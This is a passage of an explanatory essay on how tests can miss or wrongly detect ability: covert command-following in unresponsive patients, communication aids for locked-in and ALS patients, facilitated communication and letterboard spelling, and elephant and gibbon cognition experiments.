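At the bedside, 241 patients did not follow commands or speak intelligibly. Sixty of them (25%) followed commands on fMRI, EEG or both. These 60 were younger than the rest, had usually been injured longer ago, and had more often been injured by a blow to the head. Of the 108 unresponsive patients with such an injury, 39 (36%) followed commands on at least one of the two tests, compared with 4 of 45 (9%) whose brains had been deprived of oxygen, usually by cardiac arrest.

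Among the 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state, 28 (20%) had a positive result. The often-quoted figure of one in four vegetative patients is based on all 241 patients, including 101 in the minimally conscious state "minus", who already showed signs of awareness.

Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who visibly followed commands or spoke. All of them should have passed, but only 43 (38%) did.

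| Tests given | Positive among patients who did not visibly follow commands | Positive among patients who did |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| All patients | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |

The tests missed more than 60% of the patients whose ability was visible. The centres had earlier tried their methods on groups of only 5 to 16 healthy volunteers and detected ability in 70% to 100% of them.

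Part of the reason is that the tests require more than a bedside examination does. At the bedside, a patient can follow a command by squeezing a hand once, but in the scanner the same patient must understand the instructions, remember them and concentrate for minutes. Sedatives, delirium, deafness or damage to the language areas of the brain can each make a patient fail. The centres also set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false positives, which makes false negatives more common.

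Hawkins describes a woman who failed an fMRI test of this kind in an earlier study. She later recovered enough to communicate, and reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

fMRI and EEG results agreed barely more often than expected by chance. Patients' alertness fluctuates, and the two methods may measure somewhat different things, so the low agreement does not prove that either is wrong. But two reliable tests of the same ability should have identified the same patients far more often.

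### How many unresponsive patients could follow commands?

If the tests miss most of the patients who can follow commands, the true share of unresponsive patients who can do so is probably higher than 25%. A simple correction gives an estimate of how much higher, but that estimate changes easily.

Let $p$ be the share of unresponsive patients who can follow commands, $s$ the sensitivity of the tests, and $f$ the false-positive rate, which is the share of patients *without* the ability who get a positive result anyway. The observed rate of positive results, $r$, then has two parts:

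$$r = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

Of the 241 patients, 60 (24.9%) tested positive. Among patients who visibly followed commands, 43 of 112 (38.4%) tested positive, which gives an estimate of the test's sensitivity. Nobody knows the false-positive rate. If it is zero, correcting for sensitivity implies that about 156 of the 241 patients (65%) could follow commands. That share falls to 60% if the false-positive rate is 5%, and to 27% if it is 20%. At 25%, the result is consistent with none of the 241 patients being able to follow commands.

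The 60% figure illustrates how the answer depends on the two error rates and is not a finding. With a sample of only 112, the sensitivity could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 48%. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the tests are equally sensitive in both groups, which is doubtful.

Patients who show no response at the bedside may have worse injuries than those who respond. If they tire faster or lose track of the task more easily, the tests will miss even more of them, and the true share is higher than the correction suggests. Among the visibly responsive patients, the tests did detect a smaller share of those in worse condition, with positive results in 26 of the 77 (34%) who were still minimally conscious, compared with 17 of the 35 (49%) who had recovered beyond that state. But a patient who understands everything and has lost only the ability to move may be better at imagining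 playing tennis for five minutes than one who can barely squeeze a hand. If the sensitivity for unresponsive patients were 70%, the bottom of the range for healthy volunteers, and the false-positive rate were 5%, the corrected share would be only 31%.

The patients were also a convenience sample, meaning that the centres tested whoever was available. Patients tested long after their injury had survived it and had families or doctors who brought them to a research hospital. The share with a positive result ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, probably because both the patients and the methods differed. Corrections of this kind cannot give the rate among vegetative patients in general.

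Newer tests may be more sensitive. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* tested a portable method that uses light to measure blood oxygen in the outer brain. It detected a response in 18 of 19 healthy volunteers, 8 of 13 minimally conscious patients and 8 of 23 unresponsive patients (35%). The result for unresponsive patients again means little without a false-positive rate.

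### Positive results without any commands

False positives also do harm. A family may continue a treatment that the patient would not have wanted, or wrongly believe that the patient is communicating with them, as happened with Rom Houben, a Belgian patient whose typed messages came from his helper.

In 2011 Damian Cruse and colleagues reported in the *Lancet* that EEG showed 3 of 16 patients diagnosed as vegetative following commands. They had asked the patients to imagine moving a hand in some blocks of trials and their toes in others, and trained a program to tell the two apart. Another team was sceptical, partly because the task was hard for people with such injuries. Cruse and colleagues gave that team the data and the software.

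In *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* (2013), Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues found that the original analysis had treated every trial as independent, which was untrue of the patients' recordings. Muscle tension and wakefulness drifted over the session, so trials in the same block resembled one another whatever the patient was imagining. A program could therefore tell a "hand" block from the "toe" block next to it by muscle tension alone.

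The original analysis had always tested the program on neighbouring blocks. When Goldfine and colleagues paired blocks that were further apart, the program's accuracy fell to chance for one of the three positive patients and below chance for another. When they then used a statistical test that accounted for the blocks and the number of people tested, the positive results among healthy volunteers remained significant, but none of the patients' results did.

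The reanalysis removed the evidence that these three patients had followed commands, but it did not show that they were unable to. Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, used EEG with a simpler task. They asked a patient whom doctors had repeatedly diagnosed as vegetative over 12 years to try to move each hand, with rests in between, and reported evidence of attempted movements.

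*False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms* (Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues, 2026) directly measured false positives by running ten published analyses on recordings in which nobody gave a command. It used ordinary clinical EEGs from 974 patients and applied each analysis's timetable of commands to them as if someone had been speaking, so any positive result had to be false.

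Seven of the ten analyses gave a positive result for between 0% and 6.9% of patients. The other three did much worse:

- A 2011 test by Goldfine's own group, which compares the strength of different EEG frequencies, gave a positive result for 23.3%.
- A 2026 method by du Bois and colleagues, which decides who may start training with a brain-computer interface, did so for 22.2%.
- A 2018 test by Guger and colleagues, which looks for the brain's response to vibrations on the skin, did so for 13.8%.

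Gorenshtein and colleagues then fixed their procedures in advance and repeated the check on 730 new patients, with similar results. They also ran the three analyses on recordings from patients in a coma about 24 hours after cardiac arrest, and the rate of positive results ranged from 11.5% to 27.3%. The du Bois method gave a positive result for 29 of 83 patients whose EEG showed hardly any activity.

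Each analysis was prone to false positives. The du Bois method searches many settings and moments for the best result, and the best of many tries looks good even in random noise. A patient would pass the 2018 test by chance about 12% of the time, and repeat runs make a chance pass more likely. Among patients with seven runs, the share with at least one positive result rose from 14% after the first run to 63% after the last.

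The 2011 Goldfine test had a fault similar to the one Goldfine and colleagues had found in Cruse's work. It treated several measurements made during one command as independent, and so greatly underestimated the uncertainty. When Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, the test gave a positive result for only 0.8% of the new patients, down from 22.9%. It still detected 93.4% of sessions in which stroke patients really were alternating between imagining movements and resting. But it could rarely tell imagining the left hand from imagining the right, so it may be detecting general mental effort rather than the specific image requested.

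These results do not mean that a fifth of the patients who tested positive in earlier studies were unaware. Gorenshtein and colleagues rebuilt most of the analyses from written descriptions, and small choices that the descriptions left out greatly affected the results. Their first version of the du Bois method gave a positive result for 26.5% of recordings, and a second version built from the same text gave one for 96% of the same recordings. A patient who hears commands without following them may also produce a different EEG from a patient who hears none.

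The check makes some studies look sounder than others. Claassen's method gave a positive result for 6.9% of the first group of patients and 3.4% of the second. Those rates would produce roughly four to seven false positives among Claassen's 104 patients, and 16 tested positive. Some of the 16 may well be false positives, but error at those rates is unlikely to explain all of them.

For the 2024 study, the check suggests that a false-positive rate near 5% is reasonable for a good EEG analysis and that 20% is possible for a bad one. Patients who had both fMRI and EEG had two chances of a false positive, and two independent tests with a 5% rate each would have a combined rate of nearly 10%. The strongest evidence of hidden awareness therefore comes from studies in which a patient did something very unlikely to happen by chance, such as answering questions correctly.

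### What guidelines recommend

The guidelines all recommend careful bedside testing, preferably with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, to judge a patient's level of consciousness. Specialists recommend repeating the test because this level fluctuates.

The guidelines are more hesitant about brain activity. Gorenshtein and colleagues report that the European guideline of 2020 recommends considering fMRI or EEG tests of command-following as one part of an assessment, and that the American guideline of 2018 allows them when bedside findings remain ambiguous. Both recommendations are weak. Britain's Royal College of Physicians wanted more research before such tests became routine. Hawkins writes that many professional societies now recommend routine testing, but the European and American guidelines, as summarised above, do not go that far.

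Few patients get these tests. Of the 96 specialists whom Schnakers and colleagues surveyed for their 2025 paper, only 28% asked patients to do something while a machine recorded their brain activity. According to Bodien and colleagues, only a few academic hospitals have the staff and equipment.

Gorenshtein and colleagues want every positive EEG result to come with two numbers: how often the same procedure, including any repeat runs, gives a positive result without commands, and how often it detects people known to be responding. They add that a negative result does not exclude awareness. One of the analyses they tested detected only 9 of 47 awake stroke patients whom researchers had asked to imagine moving a hand.

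Hawkins, who works in palliative care, thinks doctors should presume that an unresponsive patient is conscious whatever the scan shows, and should strongly consider pain relief for all such patients. She accepts that drugs that relieve pain can also reduce the alertness a patient needs for rehabilitation.

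## Aids to communication, genuine and false

Some patients who seem unresponsive can communicate without a scanner, once somebody notices which part of the body still moves. Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem, which cuts off the brain's control of the muscles. *Consciousness in the Locked-in Syndrome* (Gosseries, Bruno and colleagues, 2009) describes a classical form, in which patients can only blink or move their eyes up and down, and an incomplete form, in which some other movement survives. In the total form, patients cannot move even their eyes.

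### Who notices a locked-in patient

*The locked-in syndrome* reports a survey of 44 members of a French patients' association. Their doctors took an average of 79 days to diagnose them. Gosseries and colleagues report that a relative was the first to realise that the patient was conscious in 55% of cases, and the treating physician in only 23%. Several patients waited more than four years. The survey could only include people who were eventually recognised as conscious, so the true record is probably worse.

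The doctors' mistake is understandable, because these patients often stiffen their limbs by reflex, and a doctor who sees that may take a deliberate blink for another reflex. Some patients may also have been barely awake in the first weeks, so part of the delay may not have been an error. Relatives probably have an advantage because they spend hours talking to the patient and can see when a blink follows a question.

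Philippe Vigand, a 32-year-old Frenchman, came out of a two-month coma in 1990, and his doctors thought he was vegetative. His wife noticed that he blinked in reply to her remarks, but she had trouble convincing the doctors. Then a speech therapist tested his gag reflex, got bitten and shouted "chameau" (camel), and Vigand grinned. The therapist asked him what two plus two made, and he blinked four times. His first sentence, spelled out with a letter board, was "my feet hurt".

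*Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years* describes a man with incomplete locked-in syndrome whom a specialist centre found to be fully conscious after repeated bedside tests. The paper also reports, from clinical experience, that a diagnosis of unconsciousness is hard to change once made, and that staff can miss the first signs of recovery.

The simplest code is one blink for yes and two for no. A listener can also help the patient spell words by reciting the alphabet, often starting with the most common letters, and writing down the letter at which the patient blinks. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a magazine editor who could move only his left eyelid, dictated *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* this way. Listeners often save time by guessing the rest of a word. This gives them some influence over the message, but the patient can reject a wrong guess.

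An infrared camera that tracks the eye lets a patient write without a listener. The patient looks at a key on a virtual keyboard and selects it by blinking or holding their gaze. Vigand wrote a book about his experience with such a device.

### When the eyes stop moving

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a form of motor neurone disease, destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. A patient kept alive by a ventilator may eventually lose all control of the eyes too, which researchers call a completely locked-in state. The obvious remedy is a brain–computer interface, which turns brain activity directly into commands for a computer.

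*Brain–computer interfaces and communication in paralysis* (Kübler and Birbaumer, 2008) reviewed 35 severely ill patients, 29 of them with ALS, who had trained with brain–computer interfaces. Seven were completely locked in, and none of them achieved even yes-or-no communication. Among the other 28, patients with worse paralysis did no worse with the interface. Performance seemed to decline only once paralysis was complete, and Kübler and Birbaumer asked in the subtitle whether goal-directed thinking dies out in completely paralysed people.

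Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* that an intention normally leads to an action, which has an effect. On this reasoning, a person whose intentions never have any effect might gradually stop forming them, much as an animal stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food.

Seven failures were weak evidence for such a bold theory. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, seven failures in seven patients are compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%. The interfaces or damage from the disease itself could also have caused the failures. Kübler and Birbaumer put the theory as a question, but they also state without qualification in their abstract that voluntary brain regulation for communication is possible at every stage of paralysis except this one.

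### A retracted success

Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues (2017) then reported, in *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State*, that four completely locked-in patients had answered spoken yes-or-no questions by thought, using a system that measured blood oxygen in the brain with near-infrared light. S-GE, a Swiss trade-promotion agency, quoted Niels Birbaumer, the paper's senior author, as saying that the results "overturn my own theory".

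Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at Birbaumer's university, reanalysed the published data in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019). He found that a program trained to tell "yes" from "no" was right 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. It did not do significantly better than chance on any of the 42 days.

Spüler also found the fault in the statistics. The team had averaged each measurement channel over all questions and sessions and treated the channels as independent evidence. But neighbouring channels record nearly the same thing, so their close agreement made tiny differences look significant. When Spüler randomly shuffled the answers ten times, the method found a significant difference all ten times. He could not explain how the team had got accuracies above 70% in live sessions, and some of the original data were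 not public.

Spüler had also alleged misconduct. The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's main research funder, investigated. Its *Scientific Misconduct* (2019) reports that the researchers had not filmed all the examinations, contrary to the paper's description, and had left out a lot of data without making this clear. The DFG barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants for five years and Ujwal Chaudhary, the first author, for three.

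The journal retracted the paper in December 2019. *Retraction* (2019) states that the authors stood by their data and conclusions. Birbaumer sued the DFG, and the two sides settled in 2022. DFG (2022) reports that they agreed the funder had followed its rules and the sanctions would end in January 2023. It also reports that the court never ruled on the allegations themselves.

The DFG had not judged whether completely locked-in people can communicate. Without the 2017 results, the evidence on that question was roughly what it had been in 2008.

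### One man and an implant

Chaudhary and Birbaumer were already working with another patient, a German man with ALS born in 1985. He had used an eye tracker until he could no longer fix his gaze, then a spelling system in which his family watched his eyes, and then a computer that detected his eye movements through electrodes. The computer system failed in February 2019, and the next month surgeons implanted two 64-electrode arrays in the parts of his brain that control movement.

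For almost three months the implant was useless for communication. The team asked him to try or imagine moving his eyes, hand, tongue or foot, and found no consistent signal. If they had stopped there, he would have counted as another failure in support of the theory. Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022), in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, describe the method they tried next:

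1. The computer measures how fast a few nerve cells are firing and plays a tone that rises when they fire faster.
2. The patient hears a high or low target tone and tries to match it. A high tone means yes and a low tone means no.
3. If he matches about 80% of the targets, he moves on to spelling. A synthetic voice reads out groups of letters and then single letters, and he accepts or rejects each one by changing the tone.

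He could change the tone on the first day and was choosing letters 20 days later. His first task was to copy names, and he correctly spelled his own, his wife's and his son's. He then asked for his head to be raised when visitors came, for a beer through his feeding tube and for an album by the band Tool. He also told his four-year-old that he loved him.

He spelled about one character a minute. He produced intelligible messages on 44 of the 135 days with sessions. On 28 days he did not reach the spelling stage, and on the other 63 he spelled nothing intelligible. Three of the paper's own authors judged what was intelligible, and some of the output needed interpretation. For example, they read "kop?f immerlqz gerad" as a request to keep his head straight.

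These weaknesses matter, especially in a study led by two researchers whom a funder had just sanctioned. The DFG objected when people described the new paper as Birbaumer's "rehabilitation". But generous reading of the patient's output can't explain the results. In the practice blocks just before spelling, the patient matched 86.6% of 5,700 target tones, which came in an unpredictable order. Guessing would have matched about half. The speller offered 30 options, so if all were equally likely, ten particular characters in a row would come up by chance about once in 590 trillion attempts. Many different phrases would have satisfied the raters, but far too few to make chance a plausible explanation. No helper chose the letters, although the experimenters selected which nerve cells to use and readjusted the settings by hand.

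The case refutes the blanket claim that communication is impossible once a patient has no usable movement, but its implications for the theory are less clear. Silvoni and colleagues, who include Birbaumer, write that the theory would be disproved if a single patient learned to use an interface *after* becoming completely paralysed. This man learned the tone task after losing his eye movements, and he was still spelling more than a year later. But he already knew the arrangement of letters from his previous system, and he had been unable to communicate for only a few months when he began. A later analysis also found faint differences in his eye movements between yes and no, too small to use, so his paralysis may not have been complete. Silvoni and colleagues want to reformulate the theory to take into account how long a patient has been immobile.

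Experts may still be right to deny capacity in some patients. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* (Gobert, Merida and colleagues, 2025) describes two men with very advanced ALS. One man's EEG showed that he could still count tones on request three months after he had last communicated with his eyes, but this response was gone about a year later. The other man never showed it, and neither could control a brain–computer interface.

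The failure with the interface means little by itself. In earlier trials, 17 of 18 healthy people used it successfully, but none of the three people who were locked in after a brainstem injury did. The condition of the men's brains is more informative. Both brains had shrunk and used far less glucose than normal, similar to those of patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Gobert and colleagues think the disease itself may eventually destroy consciousness, though they cannot rule out that long paralysis contributes. They also accept that no test can firmly prove that awareness is absent.

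### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand, wrist or elbow of a disabled person who types or points to letters. The method spread in the early 1990s, mainly among people working with autistic children and adults who spoke little or not at all. Some of those children began to produce fluent sentences, and experts seemed to have badly underestimated them.

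But two people were now moving one hand, and nobody could tell by watching which of them was choosing the letters. A message-passing test can show who is choosing. The tester gives the speller information that the helper does not have, and then asks for it. *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence* (Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues) describes the strictest version, in which neither person knows what the other has seen. *Coma Confusion Resolved*, from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, describes a version with headphones. The speller and the helper sometimes hear the same question and sometimes different ones, and the tester checks which question the typed answer fits.

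In 1993 Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues published one of the first controlled studies, with 12 autistic people from a residential programme and nine of their facilitators. The spellers had to name pictures of everyday objects, and they named none correctly when the facilitator could not see the picture. In other trials the speller and the facilitator each saw a picture without knowing whether the other's was the same. When the pictures differed, the only correct answers named the picture the facilitator had seen.

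That last result is much more informative than the failures alone. A speller might fail to name a cup because of nerves, poor sight or a dislike of tests, but none of these would explain why the speller typed "shoe" when the facilitator was looking at a shoe.

Later experiments gave the same result. *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a review for the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control" and concluded that the technique has no validity. Hemsley and colleagues updated the review in 2018 and found no new authorship experiments. Supporters had published three further studies based on facilitated interviews, but had assumed that the messages were genuine.

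Most facilitators seem to have been sincere, and many willingly took part in the tests. They made the movements themselves but felt that the other person was making them. Even so, parents and carers have been accused in facilitated messages of sexual abuse that had not happened.

### Rom Houben

Rom Houben was 20 when a car crash in 1983 left him in what his doctors believed was a vegetative state. More than two decades later, the neurologist Steven Laureys and his team in Liège re-examined him with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised and a brain scan, and found he was conscious. In November 2009, news media worldwide reported the story, along with eloquent messages in his name that called the discovery his "second birth". The messages were typed with a speech therapist holding his hand over the keyboard, and she said she could feel him guiding her.

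Houben's family and other doctors had brought in the therapist; Laureys had not prescribed the technique. A basic test had seemed to confirm that the words were Houben's, but Laureys then tested the method more carefully. ABC News' *Words of Man Thought to be 'Vegetable' Were False* (2010) reports that Houben could not name an object he was shown while the therapist was out of the room. According to the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, he was tested on 15 objects and words and got none right. The technique failed with two of the three patients in Laureys's study, including Houben.

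Some commentators then doubted that Houben was conscious at all. The Oxford Uehiro Centre points out that this doesn't follow, because the corrected diagnosis rested on the examination and the scan, not the typing. Laureys had found Houben to be minimally conscious, which is far short of being able to give interviews. Experts had been wrong to call him unaware, but the helper's messages made that error look much larger than it was.

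### Letterboards and a clever horse

In newer methods, such as the rapid prompting method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper doesn't touch the autistic person. The helper holds up a letterboard or tablet and gives spoken prompts or gestures while the person points. More than 100 clinics and schools now teach these methods, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*. In spring 2026 a book credited to Woody Brown, an autistic man whose mother helps him communicate with a letterboard, became a bestseller in the United States.

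The case of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, shows how a helper could choose the letters without ever touching the speller. In 1904 Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read and tell the time, tapping out his answers with a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, took no money for the shows, and Hans often answered strangers correctly when von Osten was away. A commission of experts found no trickery.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew. In one test von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them, so only Hans had heard both. Hans nearly always got these sums wrong, but when a questioner knew the answer he was nearly always right, unless blinkers stopped him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and raised their heads very slightly at the correct tap,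 and that Hans stopped when they did. They did not know they were doing it, and Pfungst found the movement hard to suppress even after he had discovered it. He then played the horse's part, tapping with his hand while visitors thought of a number, and could read the answer from almost all of them.

Clever Hans needed only one cue, the signal to stop tapping. A speller would need a cue for every letter, but a helper who holds the board could supply them by shifting it, prompting, and deciding when a letter counts. This does not prove that helpers steer the spelling. But a video in which nobody touches the speller cannot rule it out, and neither can the helper's honesty, because a helper can give cues without knowing it.

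Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Facilitated spelling* (2026) objects to the comparison with Clever Hans because it seems to put autistic people on a level with horses. But Pfungst's discovery was mostly about the questioners, who were intelligent adults.

### The 2026 review and its critics

In *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) searched for controlled tests of who writes the letterboard messages. They screened 5,856 records and found none that met their criteria. They want the methods stopped until somebody has done such tests.

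The large number is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the records were search results that the reviewers excluded after reading the abstract. They read only 25 publications in full, and had written in advance that they expected few or no studies. Since nobody had run an adequate test, the review cannot show that letterboard users *fail* such tests.

One message-passing study, of a mother and her minimally verbal son, was about to appear in a journal in 2018 when the mother withdrew her consent, saying that her identity had been compromised. The abstract, still online, reports no evidence of authentic communication. The study tested only one pair, so it is weak evidence about anyone else.

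Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia whose child spells with a letterboard, is the methods' best-known academic defender. He argues that the reviewers excluded most of the relevant evidence by accepting only message-passing designs. He compares this to reviewing whether six-month-olds know that hidden objects still exist by counting only studies that test whether the babies reach for the objects. Such a review might well find no evidence, although decades of research with other methods show that six-month-olds do know it.

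The comparison is fair up to a point. Locked-in patients show that a capacity can be detectable through one response channel and not another. But the comparison helps here only if Jaswal's other methods can distinguish a speller's own words from a helper's.

In 2020 Jaswal and his colleagues fitted nine letterboard users with eye trackers. The users typically looked at a letter about half a second before pointing to it, which Jaswal takes as evidence that they were spelling their own thoughts. The result counts against the idea that they were pointing at random while the helper made up the words. But a user who had learned to follow the helper's cues would also look at each letter before pointing to it. The study could not rule out such cues, because the helpers held the boards and knew what the conversation was about.

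In a later study, Jaswal's team had 31 nonspeaking autistic people tap letters as they lit up on a tablet. The participants were quicker when the letters spelled a sentence, which suggests that many of them knew something about written English. Katharine Beals, one of the 2026 reviewers, has published a reply, *Illusions of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*. Knowing which letters tend to follow one another falls well short of being able to compose a message, and people might learn it from years of practice at a letterboard. Still, the study gives some reason to think that certain participants can do more than their speech suggests.

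According to Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, a study co-written by Helen Tager-Flusberg, a critic of letterboard methods, suggests that about a quarter of nonspeaking autistic people understand more language than they can express. A person can doubt letterboard methods and still accept that such people exist.

Jaswal and others also point to people who learned with a helper and now type alone. These people can plainly write, but that does not prove that they wrote what they spelled earlier with a helper, let alone that others wrote what they spelled. Without a comparison group, nobody can say whether the independent typists learned to write by using the letterboard. David Amaral, a psychiatry professor who invited Jaswal to write a commentary for the journal he edits, thinks some autistic people may benefit from spelling, particularly those who go on to spell independently. He would like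 researchers to use a range of methods, including message-passing tests with enough participants to see for whom spelling works.

Jaswal and his co-authors do not want more message-passing studies, and think a randomised trial would be inappropriate at this stage. Many advocates consider message-passing unethical and say it makes spellers so anxious that they fail. Anxiety is a reasonable worry about any test, but a good design can control for it by mixing in trials in which the helper does see the picture. The speller faces the same room, task and strain in both kinds of trial. If the answers are right only when the helper has seen the picture, anxiety does not explain the difference.

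### Checking who wrote the message

An aid is genuine if it can deliver something that the user knows and the helper does not. A nervous user need not do this every time. Suppose that a tester draws ten pictures at random, each from the same set of 20, and shows them only to the speller. If the speller's chance of naming each one is $q$, the chance of getting at least three right is

$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{10}{k} q^k (1-q)^{10-k}$$

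A helper who is guessing has $q = 0.05$ and gets three or more right only about 1% of the time. A speller so anxious that only half the answers come out right has $q = 0.5$ and passes about 95% of the time. So the test can keep false positives rare while still allowing many mistakes. If the tester shows the helper a different picture, the tester can also count how often the typed word names what the helper saw.

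The tester has to keep the helper from learning the information, even through hints from others in the room. The test should also use something easy, such as a picture of a dog, so that a failure is less likely to be caused by trouble with reading or memory.

The other way to check is to remove the helper. Vigand wrote with a camera that followed his eye, and the man with the implant chose his letters through a computer. But a machine can also produce false messages, as the 2017 analysis did when it found significant answers in shuffled data. A machine's makers therefore need to run it on signals that carry no answer and confirm that it finds none.

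When an aid fails these checks, its messages no longer count as evidence about the person, and what the person understands remains an open question. In Houben's case, the remaining evidence was the bedside examination and the scan, which still showed that he was conscious.

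## Elephants, gibbons and chimpanzees that failed the wrong tests

An animal cannot explain why it failed a test. It may lack the ability, but it may also have hands unsuited to the apparatus or no interest in the reward. Researchers can find out only by changing the test. Researchers overturned some well-known denials of animal abilities this way, though people often later claimed more than the new tests supported.

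### Gibbons and strings

Gibbons, small Asian apes that swing from branch to branch, have long fingers that make good hooks but are bad at picking up thin things from a flat surface. In a string-pulling test, an animal has to pull a string to bring food within reach. In *Different Minds* (Mirsky, 2016), the primatologist Frans de Waal says that people had "declared" gibbons "stupid" because they did nothing in such a test. He says they responded only after Benjamin Beck placed the strings where they could grab them.

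Cunningham (2006), in *Cognitive Flexibility in Gibbons (Hylobatidae)*, describes Beck's 1967 experiment. Beck gave four gibbons string-pulling problems, testing them one at a time with the ends of the strings raised above the table. The easiest problem was a single string with a piece of banana at the far end, and the gibbons solved it in about nine seconds. In the hardest, the string ran from the cage out around a peg and back, with the banana partway along. Pulling the loose end did nothing, while pulling the end tied to the cage at first moved the food further away. All four solved this problem, in 94 seconds on average, although one never solved an easier one.

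Beck thought the gibbons might have had an insight, because in 8 of 12 trials on the hardest problem they made the correct pull straight after a break. But in 11 of the 12 they had already pulled the wrong end, often repeatedly, so they may have learned by trial and error.

The experiment shows that gibbons can solve string problems, but not that raising the strings made the difference, because Cunningham's account includes no trials with flat strings. She calls it the only experiment of its kind with gibbons and mentions no earlier one that they had failed. The popular story also varies. In Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart*, the gibbons fail with a thin stick, not a string. But gibbons did have a poor reputation. In 1929 Robert and Ada Yerkes judged a gibbon clearly inferior to the great apes after it took until the third day to open a bolted food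 box.

In Cunningham's experiments, gibbons could pull in food with a rake when the two were already lined up, but none worked out how to turn the rake into position. They also showed little interest in handling the objects, so she does not treat the failure as proof of a mental limit.

### A cube for an elephant

Elephants had a reputation for failing problems that chimpanzees solve suddenly, without trial and error. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (2011), Foerder, Galloway and colleagues tested three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington. The researchers first gave the elephants bamboo sticks and put fruit out of reach beyond the bars. The elephants scratched themselves and hit the walls with the sticks, but never used one to try to reach the fruit.

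The researchers then hung fruit from a cable in the yard. They provided sticks and something to stand on, which was a plastic cube for Kandula, a seven-year-old male, and a metal tub for the two adult females. Kandula did nothing useful with the cube for six sessions. In the seventh he rolled it under the fruit, put his front feet on it and reached up. The next day he used it nine times to reach food and other things, including the blossom on an overhanging branch. When the researchers hid the cube he fetched it, and when they took it away he used a tractor tyre and later a large ball.

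Foerder and colleagues think elephants failed earlier tests because researchers treated the trunk like a primate's hand. An elephant finds food by smelling and feeling with the tip of its trunk. When it holds a stick, the tip curls back and may close, so the elephant loses track of the food. Other researchers had already attributed elephants' poor results to widely spaced neurons in their brains, which might slow thinking, but there was no deficit to explain if the sticks caused those results.

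The experiment did not directly test the explanation about smell, and the females never moved their tub in 28 sessions, although using it would have left their trunks free. One of them, Kandula's mother, had done what the test required before. When she was an adolescent, people had several times seen her move objects and stand on them to reach things.

It is also debatable whether Kandula had an insight. *The irreconcilability of insight*, a 2024 review, collects several definitions of the word from animal studies. Kandula had also climbed onto the cube in the first session, so he knew it would hold him. But nobody had trained him to move the cube in order to stand on it, so his success is good evidence that an elephant can combine the two actions without training.

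### A bigger mirror

In 1989 the psychologist Daniel Povinelli reported that two Asian elephants had failed the mirror test of self-recognition. According to *Sociality and self-awareness in animals*, they could use the mirror to find food, so they understood something about reflections. But the mirror was fairly small and out of reach of their trunks.

In *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006) thought the size of the mirror mattered and that elephants needed to be able to touch it. They put up a mirror almost two and a half metres square at the Bronx Zoo and let three females, Happy, Maxine and Patty, explore it. None of them treated the reflection as another elephant. All three repeatedly moved their trunks and heads in front of the mirror, and Maxine put the tip of her trunk into her mouth as if looking inside.

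A keeper then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and, in case the elephants were reacting to the smell or feel of the paint, an invisible cross in nearly identical paint on the other. While at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it, Happy touched her head on or close to the white cross 12 times and never close to the invisible one. Maxine and Patty touched neither cross.

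Happy's result is hard to dismiss as chance, but the larger mirror may not explain it. If one elephant in three passes with a mirror of any size, two elephants will both fail $(2/3)^2$ of the time, or 44%. Povinelli's null result would therefore be quite likely even if his mirror was adequate.

Happy also ignored the marks on every later occasion. Plotnik and colleagues suggest that the elephants had lost interest, and that animals which cover themselves with mud may not care about a spot of paint. That could be true, but it has to be tested separately. Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025), in *Wild recognition*, did this with 51 wild baboons by shining a laser pointer on parts of the body the baboons could see directly and on their faces, which they could see only in a mirror. The baboons often reacted to the spot on an arm or leg but hardly ever to the one on the face, so indifference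 to marks does not explain their failure. A similar comparison would help with elephants.

Researchers still disagree about the evidence for self-recognition in Asian elephants. *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* (Mildener, Buchman and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the species with such evidence, whereas *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* calls the finding very uncertain because it depends on a single elephant, Happy.

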